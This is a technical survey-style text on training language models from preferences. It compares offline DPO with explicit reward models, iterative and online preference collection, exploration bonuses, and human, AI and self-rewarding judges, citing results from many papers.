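Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, calculate how much data a separate reward model could save. In their example, a response has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$. Fitting a reward model that uses only a few features can reduce the error to about $(k \log d)/n$. If 5 features out of 1,000 matter, the second figure is about 30 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO loses this advantage because a reward that depends on only a few features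 can involve many of the policy's parameters.

Using a separate reward model can also make the policy worse. Shi and colleagues show that if the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as training against that reward model, even with unlimited data. They mention InstructGPT as a case where the two networks' capacities clearly differed, since its reward model was far smaller than its largest policy.

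### Putting the reward model's judgments into offline training

If much of the benefit comes from the explicit reward model, developers might get it without generating new responses. To test this, Zhang and colleagues first compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. They used a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters and a larger "golden" reward model as the ground truth. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and an explicit reward model chose the best and worst response to each prompt.

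Iterative DPO reached an average win rate of 72.7% against the supervised model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the three rounds with an implicit reward as the judge, the win rate fell to 66.8%. Sampling fresh responses therefore gained 3.5 points over offline DPO with the implicit reward, the weaker judge, and using the better judge added another 5.9.

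The paper attributes the difference between the judges to the last layer of the network. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the explicit reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while that of the language model, which serves as the implicit reward model, has about 103 million. When both were trained on pairs with randomly assigned labels, the more flexible implicit model memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit one stayed close to guessing. Real preference labels contain a lot of noise, so a model that memorises less easily should make a better judge.

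Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization), trains on the original pairs but replaces their all-or-nothing labels. An explicit reward model first estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the preferred response would win. DP3O then trains the policy's implicit reward to match a target between this estimate and the original label:

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With α = 1, the target is always 1 and the method is ordinary DPO. In the carpet example, response A should win about 73% of comparisons. If it won the only comparison in the dataset, DPO would push the policy to treat A as the certain winner. With α = 0.5, DP3O's target is 86.5%, and if the policy becomes more confident than that, training lowers its confidence.

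Soft targets make training less noisy because they don't depend on a single labeller's choice. But they also pass on the reward model's mistakes, so the method helps only if the reward model is accurate enough. Two methods that softened every label by the same fixed amount reached 58.3% and 54.7%, both below DPO.

| Method | Training time | Win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped |
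|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 hours | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 hours | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 hours | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

DP3O took about 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable, but in this experiment it closed only half the gap. On the larger Mistral-7B, they report that DP3O achieved similar results to iterative DPO in about half the computing time. Compared with DPO, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B, but MT-Bench scores did not change.

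### How far the explanations fit together

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough separation of the two main ingredients. They also ran DP3O in rounds, with fresh responses and soft targets from the explicit reward model:

| Source of the training signal | Original responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, or an implicit reward for fresh responses | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Explicit reward model with soft targets | 68.0% | 74.3% |

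Fresh responses added 3.5 points with the weaker judge and 6.3 points with the better one. Fresh responses and the better judge each helped alone, and they helped more together. These results come from one model and one dataset, with no reported spread between runs, so the exact contribution of each could easily differ elsewhere.

Tang and colleagues measured how well the policy ranked responses, and found that better ranking did not lead to better writing. This seems to conflict with the result from Zhang and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues varied the judge, not the policy's ability to rank. A policy gains a lot from training on better judgments of its own responses, even though becoming a better classifier of old pairs helps it little.

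The findings on order and proximity are also compatible with an advantage for explicit judges, because proximity determines which comparisons are useful to a policy at a given moment, while the judge determines whether their labels are right. Why explicit reward models judge better remains unsettled. Simple rewards, similar representations of reworded answers and resistance to memorising noise could all contribute, but none of the experiments separates their effects.

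### A judge as old as the data

The explicit reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the original preference pairs. Tang and colleagues compared the small preference model with the golden one on responses that an online policy wrote at different stages of training. The small model's accuracy fell as training progressed, though it stayed higher than that of either policy's implicit reward. They consider this decline a partial explanation for the eventual drop in the online policies' performance.

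A larger policy does not fix this. In Tang and colleagues' tests, bigger policies reached higher peaks but began to decline at a similar KL divergence, which points to the preference model as the bottleneck. (KL values for different sizes are only loosely comparable, since each policy is measured against its own starting point.)

Training also exploits small flaws in the judge. Tang and colleagues' preference model read both responses together and slightly favoured one position, even though they had randomised the order during its training. Online training readily exploited this bias, so they had the model judge each pair in both orders and used the difference between the two scores.

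Choosing the best and worst of many responses magnifies random errors too. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top answer's score will be about 1.4 too high and the bottom one's about 1.4 too low. Iterative DPO then trains on the pair as if the top answer were clearly better.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, flipping 45% of the labels left the reward model with almost nothing reliable to learn from. After three rounds, the policy lost about five out of six comparisons with the supervised model it had started from. The flipped labels harmed offline DPO much less. Fresh responses therefore help only when the reward model judging them is good enough. Otherwise, a developer would do better to train on the original pairs.

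Even an accurate reward model can only score the responses it receives. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a language model already does, because the updates depend on what the model writes. If the language model never suggests testing a cleaning product on a hidden corner of the carpet, the reward model cannot give that advice a high score.

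A frozen judge is also still limited by its original data when tasks or preferences change. Developers can get around some of these limits by using a reward model trained on other people's comparisons. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), online training with a small judge that had learned only from the fixed human-labelled pairs did substantially worse than online training with a dedicated external reward model of about the same size. But an external reward model can draw on comparisons that the original dataset lacks, so the information argument does not apply to it.

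## Collecting new preferences in rounds

New judgments can correct mistakes that a frozen reward model would keep repeating, because people then compare the answers that the policy writes now. One round of collection works like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, usually ones that no earlier round has used.
2. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt.
3. Pick two of the responses to compare.
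4. Ask a judge, such as a person or another model, which one is better.
5. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds.
6. Retrain on the combined data, either with DPO or by refitting a reward model and training the policy against it.
7. Keep the reference policy or replace it with the new policy, then return to step 1.

After the final round, the developer tests the policy from every round on held-out prompts and keeps the best one, which may not be the last. Pairs from earlier rounds usually stay in the training data. Xiong and colleagues report that Meta began preference training for Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the data throughout, and collected about 1.4 million more during training. Merging old data and replacing the reference policy can each cause failures. The developer also has to decide how many rounds to divide the label budget across.

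### One prompt over two rounds

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the policy can answer with one sentence, one paragraph or three pages. In round 1, labellers compare sentences with paragraphs and prefer the paragraph 73% of the time, which is a reward gap of 1. The simplest reward that fits these judgments adds one point for each step up in length. It therefore rates three pages one point above a paragraph, although nobody has judged a three-page answer. With β = 0.25, the best policy for this reward writes three pages more than half the time:

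| Answer | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60% | 1% | 3% |
| One paragraph | 39% | 41% | 97% |
| Three pages | 1% | 58% | Under 0.001% |

Comparing a one-paragraph answer with a three-page answer would expose this error. Two random answers from the starting policy form such a pair less than 1% of the time, but two from the policy after round 1 do so nearly half the time. The labellers in round 2 prefer the paragraph in 88% of these comparisons, so the three-page answer should score two points lower than the paragraph. After retraining on both rounds, the policy almost always writes a paragraph.

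If the reward model from round 1 had been the judge instead, the three pages would have had a 73% chance of beating the paragraph, and training on that model's choices would have made the problem worse.

### Early tests of repeated collection

Two early studies compared collecting preference judgments throughout training with collecting them all beforehand. The policy generated new responses during training in both conditions, so the comparisons isolate the effect of new judgments.

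In a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, some Pong agents learned to keep a rally going forever. In the condition that produced them, agents learned each Atari game from 5,500 simulated judgments, all on clips from the start of training. The researchers' explanation is that an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward, and the agent then maximises that part. An untrained Pong player presumably loses far more points than it scores, which would explain why the agents learned only to avoid losing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

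They also tried to choose the most useful comparisons. They trained three reward models on different samples of the judgments, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This difference was a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

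Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labellers picked the best of four responses, so they compared more responses for each prompt they read. In the offline condition, all the responses came from the original model. In the online condition, labellers also judged responses from the policy as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. They collected labels faster at the start and had three-quarters of the additional labels by halfway through training.

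Labellers preferred the policy with online collection 71% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. Online collection made no clear difference on two simpler tasks, with 5,000 labels in each condition. Labellers preferred it 50% of the time for continuing a story in a positive tone and 52% of the time for continuing one with vivid physical description. Increasing the offline labels to 20,000 didn't clearly help on these tasks either, so the reward model had probably learned most of what it needed from the first 5,000.

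The 71% figure may overstate the improvement in quality. The summarising policies mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Labellers preferred the policies' output to human-written summaries, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues warn that labellers may have relied on simple shortcuts. They also warn that evaluating a policy with the same group of labellers who trained it shows only that it has learned to satisfy them. The researchers had no estimate of how much results varied between training runs.

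Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that the timing of judgments can matter, but they predate DPO by years and used much weaker models than today's.

### Cautious offline, curious online

Xiong and colleagues later formalised the process as a *KL-regularised contextual bandit*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their payoffs only by trying them. The problem is contextual if the learner sees some information before each choice. Here that information is the prompt, each choice is a whole response, and the feedback is a comparison of two responses. "KL-regularised" refers to the KL penalty in the standard objective.

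They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the response, and that the learner has to find the weights. Let $z$ be the difference between two responses' features, and $z_i$ the same difference for each pair that people have already judged. The uncertainty about which response is better is then

$$U(z) = \sqrt{z^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} z}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}$$

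The matrix $\Sigma$ records how past pairs differed, and λ is a small positive constant. $U$ is low when a pair differs in the same way as many past pairs and high when it differs in a new way.

In the household comparisons, the better answer was always one unit clearer and one unit more correct. After 100 of them, with λ = 1, the uncertainty about another such pair is 0.10. For a pair in which one answer is one unit clearer but one unit less correct, the uncertainty is 1.41, and no number of household comparisons like these would lower it. A single judgment on a pair of this second kind lowers it to 0.82.

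Offline training requires caution under uncertainty, because nobody will judge an overrated response and correct the error. Xiong and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic margin proportional to the uncertainty, of the kind Zhao and colleagues later analysed. One version applies the margin to the policy's average response instead of to each response separately. The policy trained this way is very unlikely to do worse than the reference policy, regardless of the quality of the data.

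Coverage can be extremely thin in practice. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's responses, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) measured the KL divergence between two of Google's chat models, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B. The average was 456. At that divergence, a typical response is about $10^{198}$ times as probable under one model as under the other.

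When preferences are collected online, underrating a response is a more serious risk than overrating it. The policy will soon write an overrated response, which a judge can then reject, but it will rarely write an underrated one, so that error can persist. Xiong and colleagues address this by using two policies in each round and having the judge compare one response from each. The main policy is the best one for the current reward estimate. The other, which they call the *enhancer*, seeks responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to the main policy's. To keep the enhancer from straying too far, they require that β times its KL divergence from the main policy not exceed the uncertainty it explores.

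Leaving out constants and logarithms, this method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after about $d$ rounds of $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons each. With 10 features and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, that is 10 rounds of 1,000 comparisons. The bound does not depend on how good the original dataset was. If that dataset already covers both the best policy and the reference policy, the enhancer is unnecessary, and the second response can come from the reference policy.

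Xiong and colleagues used this simpler version in their main experiment, so the experiment did not test deliberate exploration. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and treated a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. Each method in the table could use about 77,000 judgments from the reward model, and the scores are average true rewards. Training started from a supervised model, which scored 0.27 on familiar prompts.

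| Method | Responses | Judgments | Familiar prompts | Prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step DPO | Original | Original | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | Fresh | A reward model fitted to the original ones | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Three rounds of DPO | One-third original, the rest fresh | One-third original, the rest new | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Three rounds with new judgments clearly beat one-step DPO, but most of the gain was achievable without new judgments. Multi-step rejection sampling, which repeatedly generates responses and keeps those that a frozen reward model scores highly, achieved 0.44 of the 0.52-point improvement on familiar prompts. The remaining 0.08 is too small to credit confidently to the new judgments, because the two methods differ in other ways and Xiong and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. The policy trained in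 rounds also produced answers about 10% longer, which may have raised its scores.

### A recipe with a stand-in for people

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into a recipe that open-source developers could reproduce. Because such developers can rarely afford human judgments in every round, the recipe uses a reward model to judge responses instead. It therefore collects fresh responses but no new human preferences, although the reward model was trained on a wide mix of public preference datasets.

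The starting model was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on public instruction data. Each of the three rounds used 20,000 prompts. The policy wrote 8 or 16 responses to each prompt (the paper gives both numbers), half of them at a lower temperature, which makes word choices less random. The reward model scored all the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt became a preference pair.

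Dong and colleagues then used DPO to train for two passes over all the pairs collected so far, with β = 0.1 and the original fine-tuned model as the reference. They started each round from the previous round's policy instead of the reference. This halved the training time, and they saw no loss of quality.

Choosing the best and worst responses is a practical substitute for the enhancer, because nobody has an exact formula for a large neural network's uncertainty. The two responses differ a lot, but both stay close to what the policy would normally write. For example, always choosing the best of eight responses gives a KL divergence from the policy of at most $\log 8 - 7/8$, about 1.2. Scoring responses also requires less computation than comparing every pair, since eight responses take eight evaluations to score and 28 to compare.

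But a large difference in score does not measure uncertainty, and a reward model can score two answers far apart and still rank them in the wrong order. In the carpet example, the reward model from round 1 ranks a three-page answer best and a one-sentence answer worst. If the same reward model labels that pair, the policy learns to write three pages. If people label it instead, they prefer the one-sentence answer 73% of the time, which exposes the error. The method can therefore find a useful comparison even with a faulty reward model, as long as another judge picks the winner.

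The results depended heavily on the judge:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| One-step DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Three rounds | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Three rounds, with a penalty on length | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, with a different reward model | 20.7% | 24.3% |

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests on which another language model judges the answers. Dong and colleagues' policy scored 7 to 9 points higher than one-step DPO when trained with their own reward model. When trained for the same three rounds with the other reward model, the policy scored slightly lower than one-step DPO on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on Arena-Hard. That reward model had a stronger bias towards long answers and was less accurate on reasoning questions.

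The length penalty of 0.001 reward points per character shortened the answers by about 40%, which raised the AlpacaEval score and lowered the Arena-Hard score. Arena-Hard has no correction for length, so part of the unpenalised policy's advantage there may have come from longer answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training depends heavily on the quality of the preference signal.

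### Does exploration need a bonus?

Suppose the best advice for cleaning a carpet is to test the cleaner on a hidden corner first, and the policy generates this advice in one of every 10,000 answers. A round of 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 answers, then has an 82% chance of not including it.

Missing this advice matters only if the best policy would give it often, which depends on β. Suppose the advice earns one point more than any other answer. With β = 1, the KL penalty is so strong that the best policy would give the advice only 0.03% of the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy would give it 69% of the time, so missing it would be a serious loss.

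In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should make the policy explore deliberately. They prove that ordinary sampling can fail even with two possible responses, if the reference policy rarely produces the better one. For β below about 0.087, online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for the first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons, which is about 6 at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

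Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \text{DPO loss on all pairs so far}$$

In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde{y}_i$. Minimising the added term makes the policy less likely to write the reference's typical responses, which leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. The DPO loss limits this effect by keeping the policy consistent with the judgments. The method treats untested responses optimistically, because trying one improves the policy if it is good and still yields a useful judgment if it is bad.

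XPO comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after about $C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi| / \epsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring some factors that depend on the range of rewards. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best single mix of responses covers all of them. With two possible responses, an equal mix covers every policy to within a factor of 2, however rarely the reference policy produces one of them. XPO therefore doesn't need exponentially many comparisons in the two-response example.

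The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the best policy, and that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss. Xie and colleagues expect that minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, which is also when the bonus matters most. $C_{\text{cov}}$ can also be very large for a language model. If the network could learn to give any response with certainty, $C_{\text{cov}}$ would equal the number of possible responses. In a preliminary experiment, XPO performed as well as other versions of DPO while using much less preference data.

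*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) shows that ordinary sampling can explore enough when the KL penalty is strong. One response in each pair comes from the greedy policy, which is the best policy for the current reward estimate, with no bonus for unfamiliar responses. The other comes from the reference policy, as in XPO. The greedy policy still explores a little because the KL penalty keeps it random.

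If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty limits how much the policy can change between any two rounds. No response can become more than $e^{2/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under an earlier policy. Anything that the policy is likely to write now, it therefore already had some chance of writing before, so past judgments provide information about it. Wang and colleagues use this to show that the total shortfall over $T$ comparisons is at most of order

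$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta}\, \log T\, \log(NT)$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions that the learner considers. They assume that the true reward is one of these, and that the reference gives every response some probability. Because the bound grows only with logarithms of $T$, the average shortfall falls almost as fast as $1/T$, whereas XPO's guarantee improves only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. They prove a similar result for preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, with $e^{3/\beta}$ in place of $e^{2/\beta}$.

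Earlier guarantees for greedy sampling also depended on the *eluder dimension*, which roughly measures how often new responses can surprise a learner that has fitted all its past data. Wang and colleagues removed that dependence. Guarantees for methods with an exploration bonus still include the eluder dimension but avoid the exponential factor. Leaving out constants, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the eluder dimension is larger than $e^{2/\beta}\log T$. For 5,000 comparisons, this threshold rises steeply as β falls:

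| β | Largest possible change in a response's probability | Eluder dimension above which greedy sampling has the better guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 times | 63 |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 465 |
| 0.1 | 485 million times | 4 billion |

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation. Greedy sampling did better than a method with an exploration bonus when the KL penalty was strong or moderate, but worse when it was weak. The simulation had three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and the learner received scores instead of comparisons.

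The two papers are consistent. Xie and colleagues show that the amount of data ordinary sampling needs can grow exponentially as β shrinks, and Wang and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling also grows exponentially. Neither result settles what to do at β = 0.1, the value in *RLHF Workflow*, because Wang and colleagues' bound is too loose there to give a useful guarantee and Xie and colleagues' proof of failure doesn't apply.

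The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward changes the best policy in the same way as halving β. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the average reward rose by more than 2 points during training, so their β of 0.1 was a weaker penalty than it would be for rewards between 0 and 1. Developers therefore have to test whether ordinary sampling is enough, for example by checking whether pairs from a more exploratory policy lead to better responses for the same number of judgments.

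## Who supplies the new judgments

Collecting preferences in rounds helps only if the judge has information that the old data don't contain. Developers can choose among four kinds of judge, which differ in the information they have, their cost and the errors they tend to make.

| Judge | What it adds | Cost and delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | People's opinions of the policy's latest responses | Highest price per judgment; days or weeks | Preferring answers that look right |
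| Another model | Whatever that model learned in its own training | A fraction of a cent; seconds | Repeating one bias in every judgment |
| The policy itself | No new information about people | Computing time only | Finding less and less difference between its own responses |
| Live users | Reactions during real use, and new prompts | Almost nothing per judgment; hours | Rewarding whatever pleases in the moment |

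### Paid annotators

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large Anthropic experiment with regular updates. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The first 44,000 comparisons used a model with no preference training. For the next 52,000, the model usually wrote 16 candidate responses and an early preference model selected among them. The researchers then collected 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks from policies trained with reinforcement learning, replacing the policies roughly once a week.

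The new comparisons gave the preference model more examples of very good responses but were harder to predict. The final preference model was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons from the first batch, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

To check that the gain didn't come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used 44,000 from the first batch, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, though, because a third of the second policy's data came from the middle batch.

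Further rounds would not have removed the crowdworkers' blind spots. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts.

The question annotators answer also limits what a model can learn from a round. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response. A model could learn from their choices what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

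Meta collected preferences on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of comparisons and five successive versions of the policy. Annotators wrote their own prompts and compared responses from two variants of the model. Before each new version, Meta gathered comparisons of the latest models' responses to keep the reward model accurate.

The annotators also recorded how much better the preferred response was. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 81% of the pairs they marked "significantly better", but on only 55% of those they marked "negligibly better" or were unsure about. If later rounds contain more close calls, the reward model will learn less from each judgment, though each costs the same.

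For Llama 3, Meta again collected new comparisons in each round, and annotators sometimes edited the preferred response to improve it further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model on all comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This fits Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that a policy learns most from responses similar to those it currently produces. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, so older comparisons remain useful for training it.

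### What newer reports disclose

Laboratories vary in how much they disclose about refreshing their preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, found that OpenAI described its prompts and data volumes for InstructGPT in some detail. For GPT-4, it said little beyond having collected additional comparisons and mixed in some synthetic ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch, each with new post-training, but doesn't say how many new human judgments they used.

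Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters between January 2024 and April 2025, refreshing the annotations as they went. Some annotators judged the last response in a stored conversation, while others chatted with a character and judged each reply. On the live chats, the reward model from September 2024 was about as accurate as chance (50–51%) on the next three batches. The version retrained through December reached 67% on the December batch.

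They also had three annotators judge the same pairs. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair raised a reward model's accuracy by about four points on test pairs where all three annotators agreed. The gain was only about one point when the test used a single random annotator's label. A developer who tests on single judgments could wrongly conclude that a round of collection had barely improved the reward model.

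Reserving people for the difficult cases can reduce the expense. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight rounds in which annotators verified a small "gold" set of preference pairs, and language models used those human preferences as a guide to label a larger "silver" set. Each round prioritized pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. The pairs came from existing public datasets, so the project collected new judgments without sampling new responses from a policy in training.

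### Another model as judge

A language model can judge responses as fast as the policy writes them. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced online AI feedback, in which a second language model picks the better of two new responses at each training step. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

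In one experiment, the online policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 (XS), and the large version (L) judged its responses during training. The offline policy was trained with the same DPO loss on existing human preferences. Human raters preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. The online policy also won clearly on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its responses were longer, but raters still scored its summaries higher than offline summaries of similar length.

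Guo and colleagues present this as evidence for online feedback, but the experiment changed two things at once. The online policy had fresh responses and also a judge much larger than itself. When they varied the judge's size, most of the advantage on summaries disappeared:

| Judge | Online policy's win rate against the supervised model | Against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy | 82% | 36% |
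| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% |

Another model, Gemini Pro, picked the winners for these win rates. The policy trained with the smallest judge improved on its starting point but lost to a policy trained on old human comparisons. Human raters saw less difference, scoring the two policies 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. The result also depended on the task. When PaLM 2 S trained on helpfulness prompts with the weaker XS as its judge, it beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

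A general-purpose language model used as a judge can evaluate prompts and answers that no preference dataset contains, though it may judge them badly. Its standard for a good answer comes from its training and instructions, so that standard doesn't change with people's tastes unless someone rewrites the instructions.

Instructions to the judge can have a large effect. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer responses that were "helpful and short", the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and "helpful and very short" reduced it to 40. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, though even the shortest responses scored slightly above the supervised model's 3.19. As with written rules, someone first has to notice that preferences have changed and put the change into words, which still takes some contact with people.

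A stronger judge can also supply written feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tests this on plans for alignment research experiments. In that 2026 paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy and the everyday judge, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert that gives the everyday judge written feedback. The paper uses training directly on the expert's scores as an upper limit for comparison, because consulting the expert that often would be impractical. The feedback allows the everyday judge to change during training, but only towards the expert model's judgments.

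### Dividing the work between two judges

*TS-Align* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) divided the judging between a small "student" reward model and a large "teacher". The policy, Alpaca-7B, wrote 16 responses to each of 30,000 prompts. The student, with about 370 million parameters, scored all 16 and picked the best and worst. The 13-billion-parameter teacher then checked only that pair and reversed their order if necessary. After the policy trained on the pairs with DPO, the student trained on the teacher's labels, and the process ran once more.

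GPT-4 Turbo compared the final policies with the original Alpaca model on seven sets of prompts:

| Source of the judgments | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| 40,000 existing human comparisons, offline DPO | 60.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, choosing between two fresh responses | 62.1% |
| Student alone, with no updates | 66.9% |
| Student and teacher | 69.7% |
| Teacher alone | 72.1% |

The student had learned to judge from the same 40,000 human comparisons that offline DPO used, so its 6.5-point advantage is another case of a frozen reward model improving results without new human comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than the much smaller student, probably because it was given only two responses, which often differ little, while the student could pick the best and worst of 16. Asking for scores also helped in *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), where an AI judge's scores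 agreed with people's preferences more often than its direct choices between two responses did, and training on the scores outperformed online AI feedback.

The *TS-Align* paper also gives speeds and prices for each judge, with the human figures taken from an earlier study. For 30,000 judgments, they work out as follows:

| Judge | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People | $9,000 | 13 days without a break |
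| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $14 | 15 hours |
| Teacher | Computing time only | 34 minutes |
| Student | Computing time only | 22 minutes |

At these speeds, the case for using the student is weaker than the case for replacing people. If each judgment means scoring one response, the teacher would need about nine hours to score all 480,000 responses in a round, while the student and teacher together would need about seven. Using the student therefore saves about a quarter of the time but lowers the win rate by 2.4 points. The time saved would be greater with a larger teacher.

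Labels from a single model are cheap, but the model's biases affect all 30,000 pairs. When 20 annotators have different biases, some of their mistakes cancel out. The teacher in *TS-Align* never changed, so the second round trained the student to match the teacher's judgments more closely, whether or not they were right.

### The policy as its own judge

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained scores its own responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the model writing prompts and responses, then grading each response on a five-point scale. DPO trains the model on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses, and the improved model does both the writing and the grading in the next round. Under the grading instructions reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a response earns one point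 each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, giving a useful basic answer, and being well organised and written in the manner of an AI assistant.

People influence this process only through the grading instructions and the data used to prepare the model. The model can improve only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2025) describes a related method that needs no grading instructions. It starts with a policy already trained with one round of DPO on human preferences, then uses that policy's implicit reward to rank its new responses.

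The gains can stop after a few rounds. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini independently score the preferred and rejected responses. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two became much more alike.

The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each update, shows why this slows learning:

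$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The last bracket is the change that would make the preferred response more probable minus the change that would make the rejected one more probable. If the two responses are nearly identical, the two changes are too, so they nearly cancel.

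Small gaps also make the labels less reliable. Suppose the true gap between two responses falls from 1.8 points to 0.2, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's chance of picking the better response would fall from about 90% to 56%.

Wang and colleagues found that the policy could still learn more from its own judgments despite the vanishing gradient. They widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses by taking rejected responses from the original model when those scored lower, and preferred responses from a temporary policy trained one step ahead when those scored higher. Two rounds of this method used about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training.

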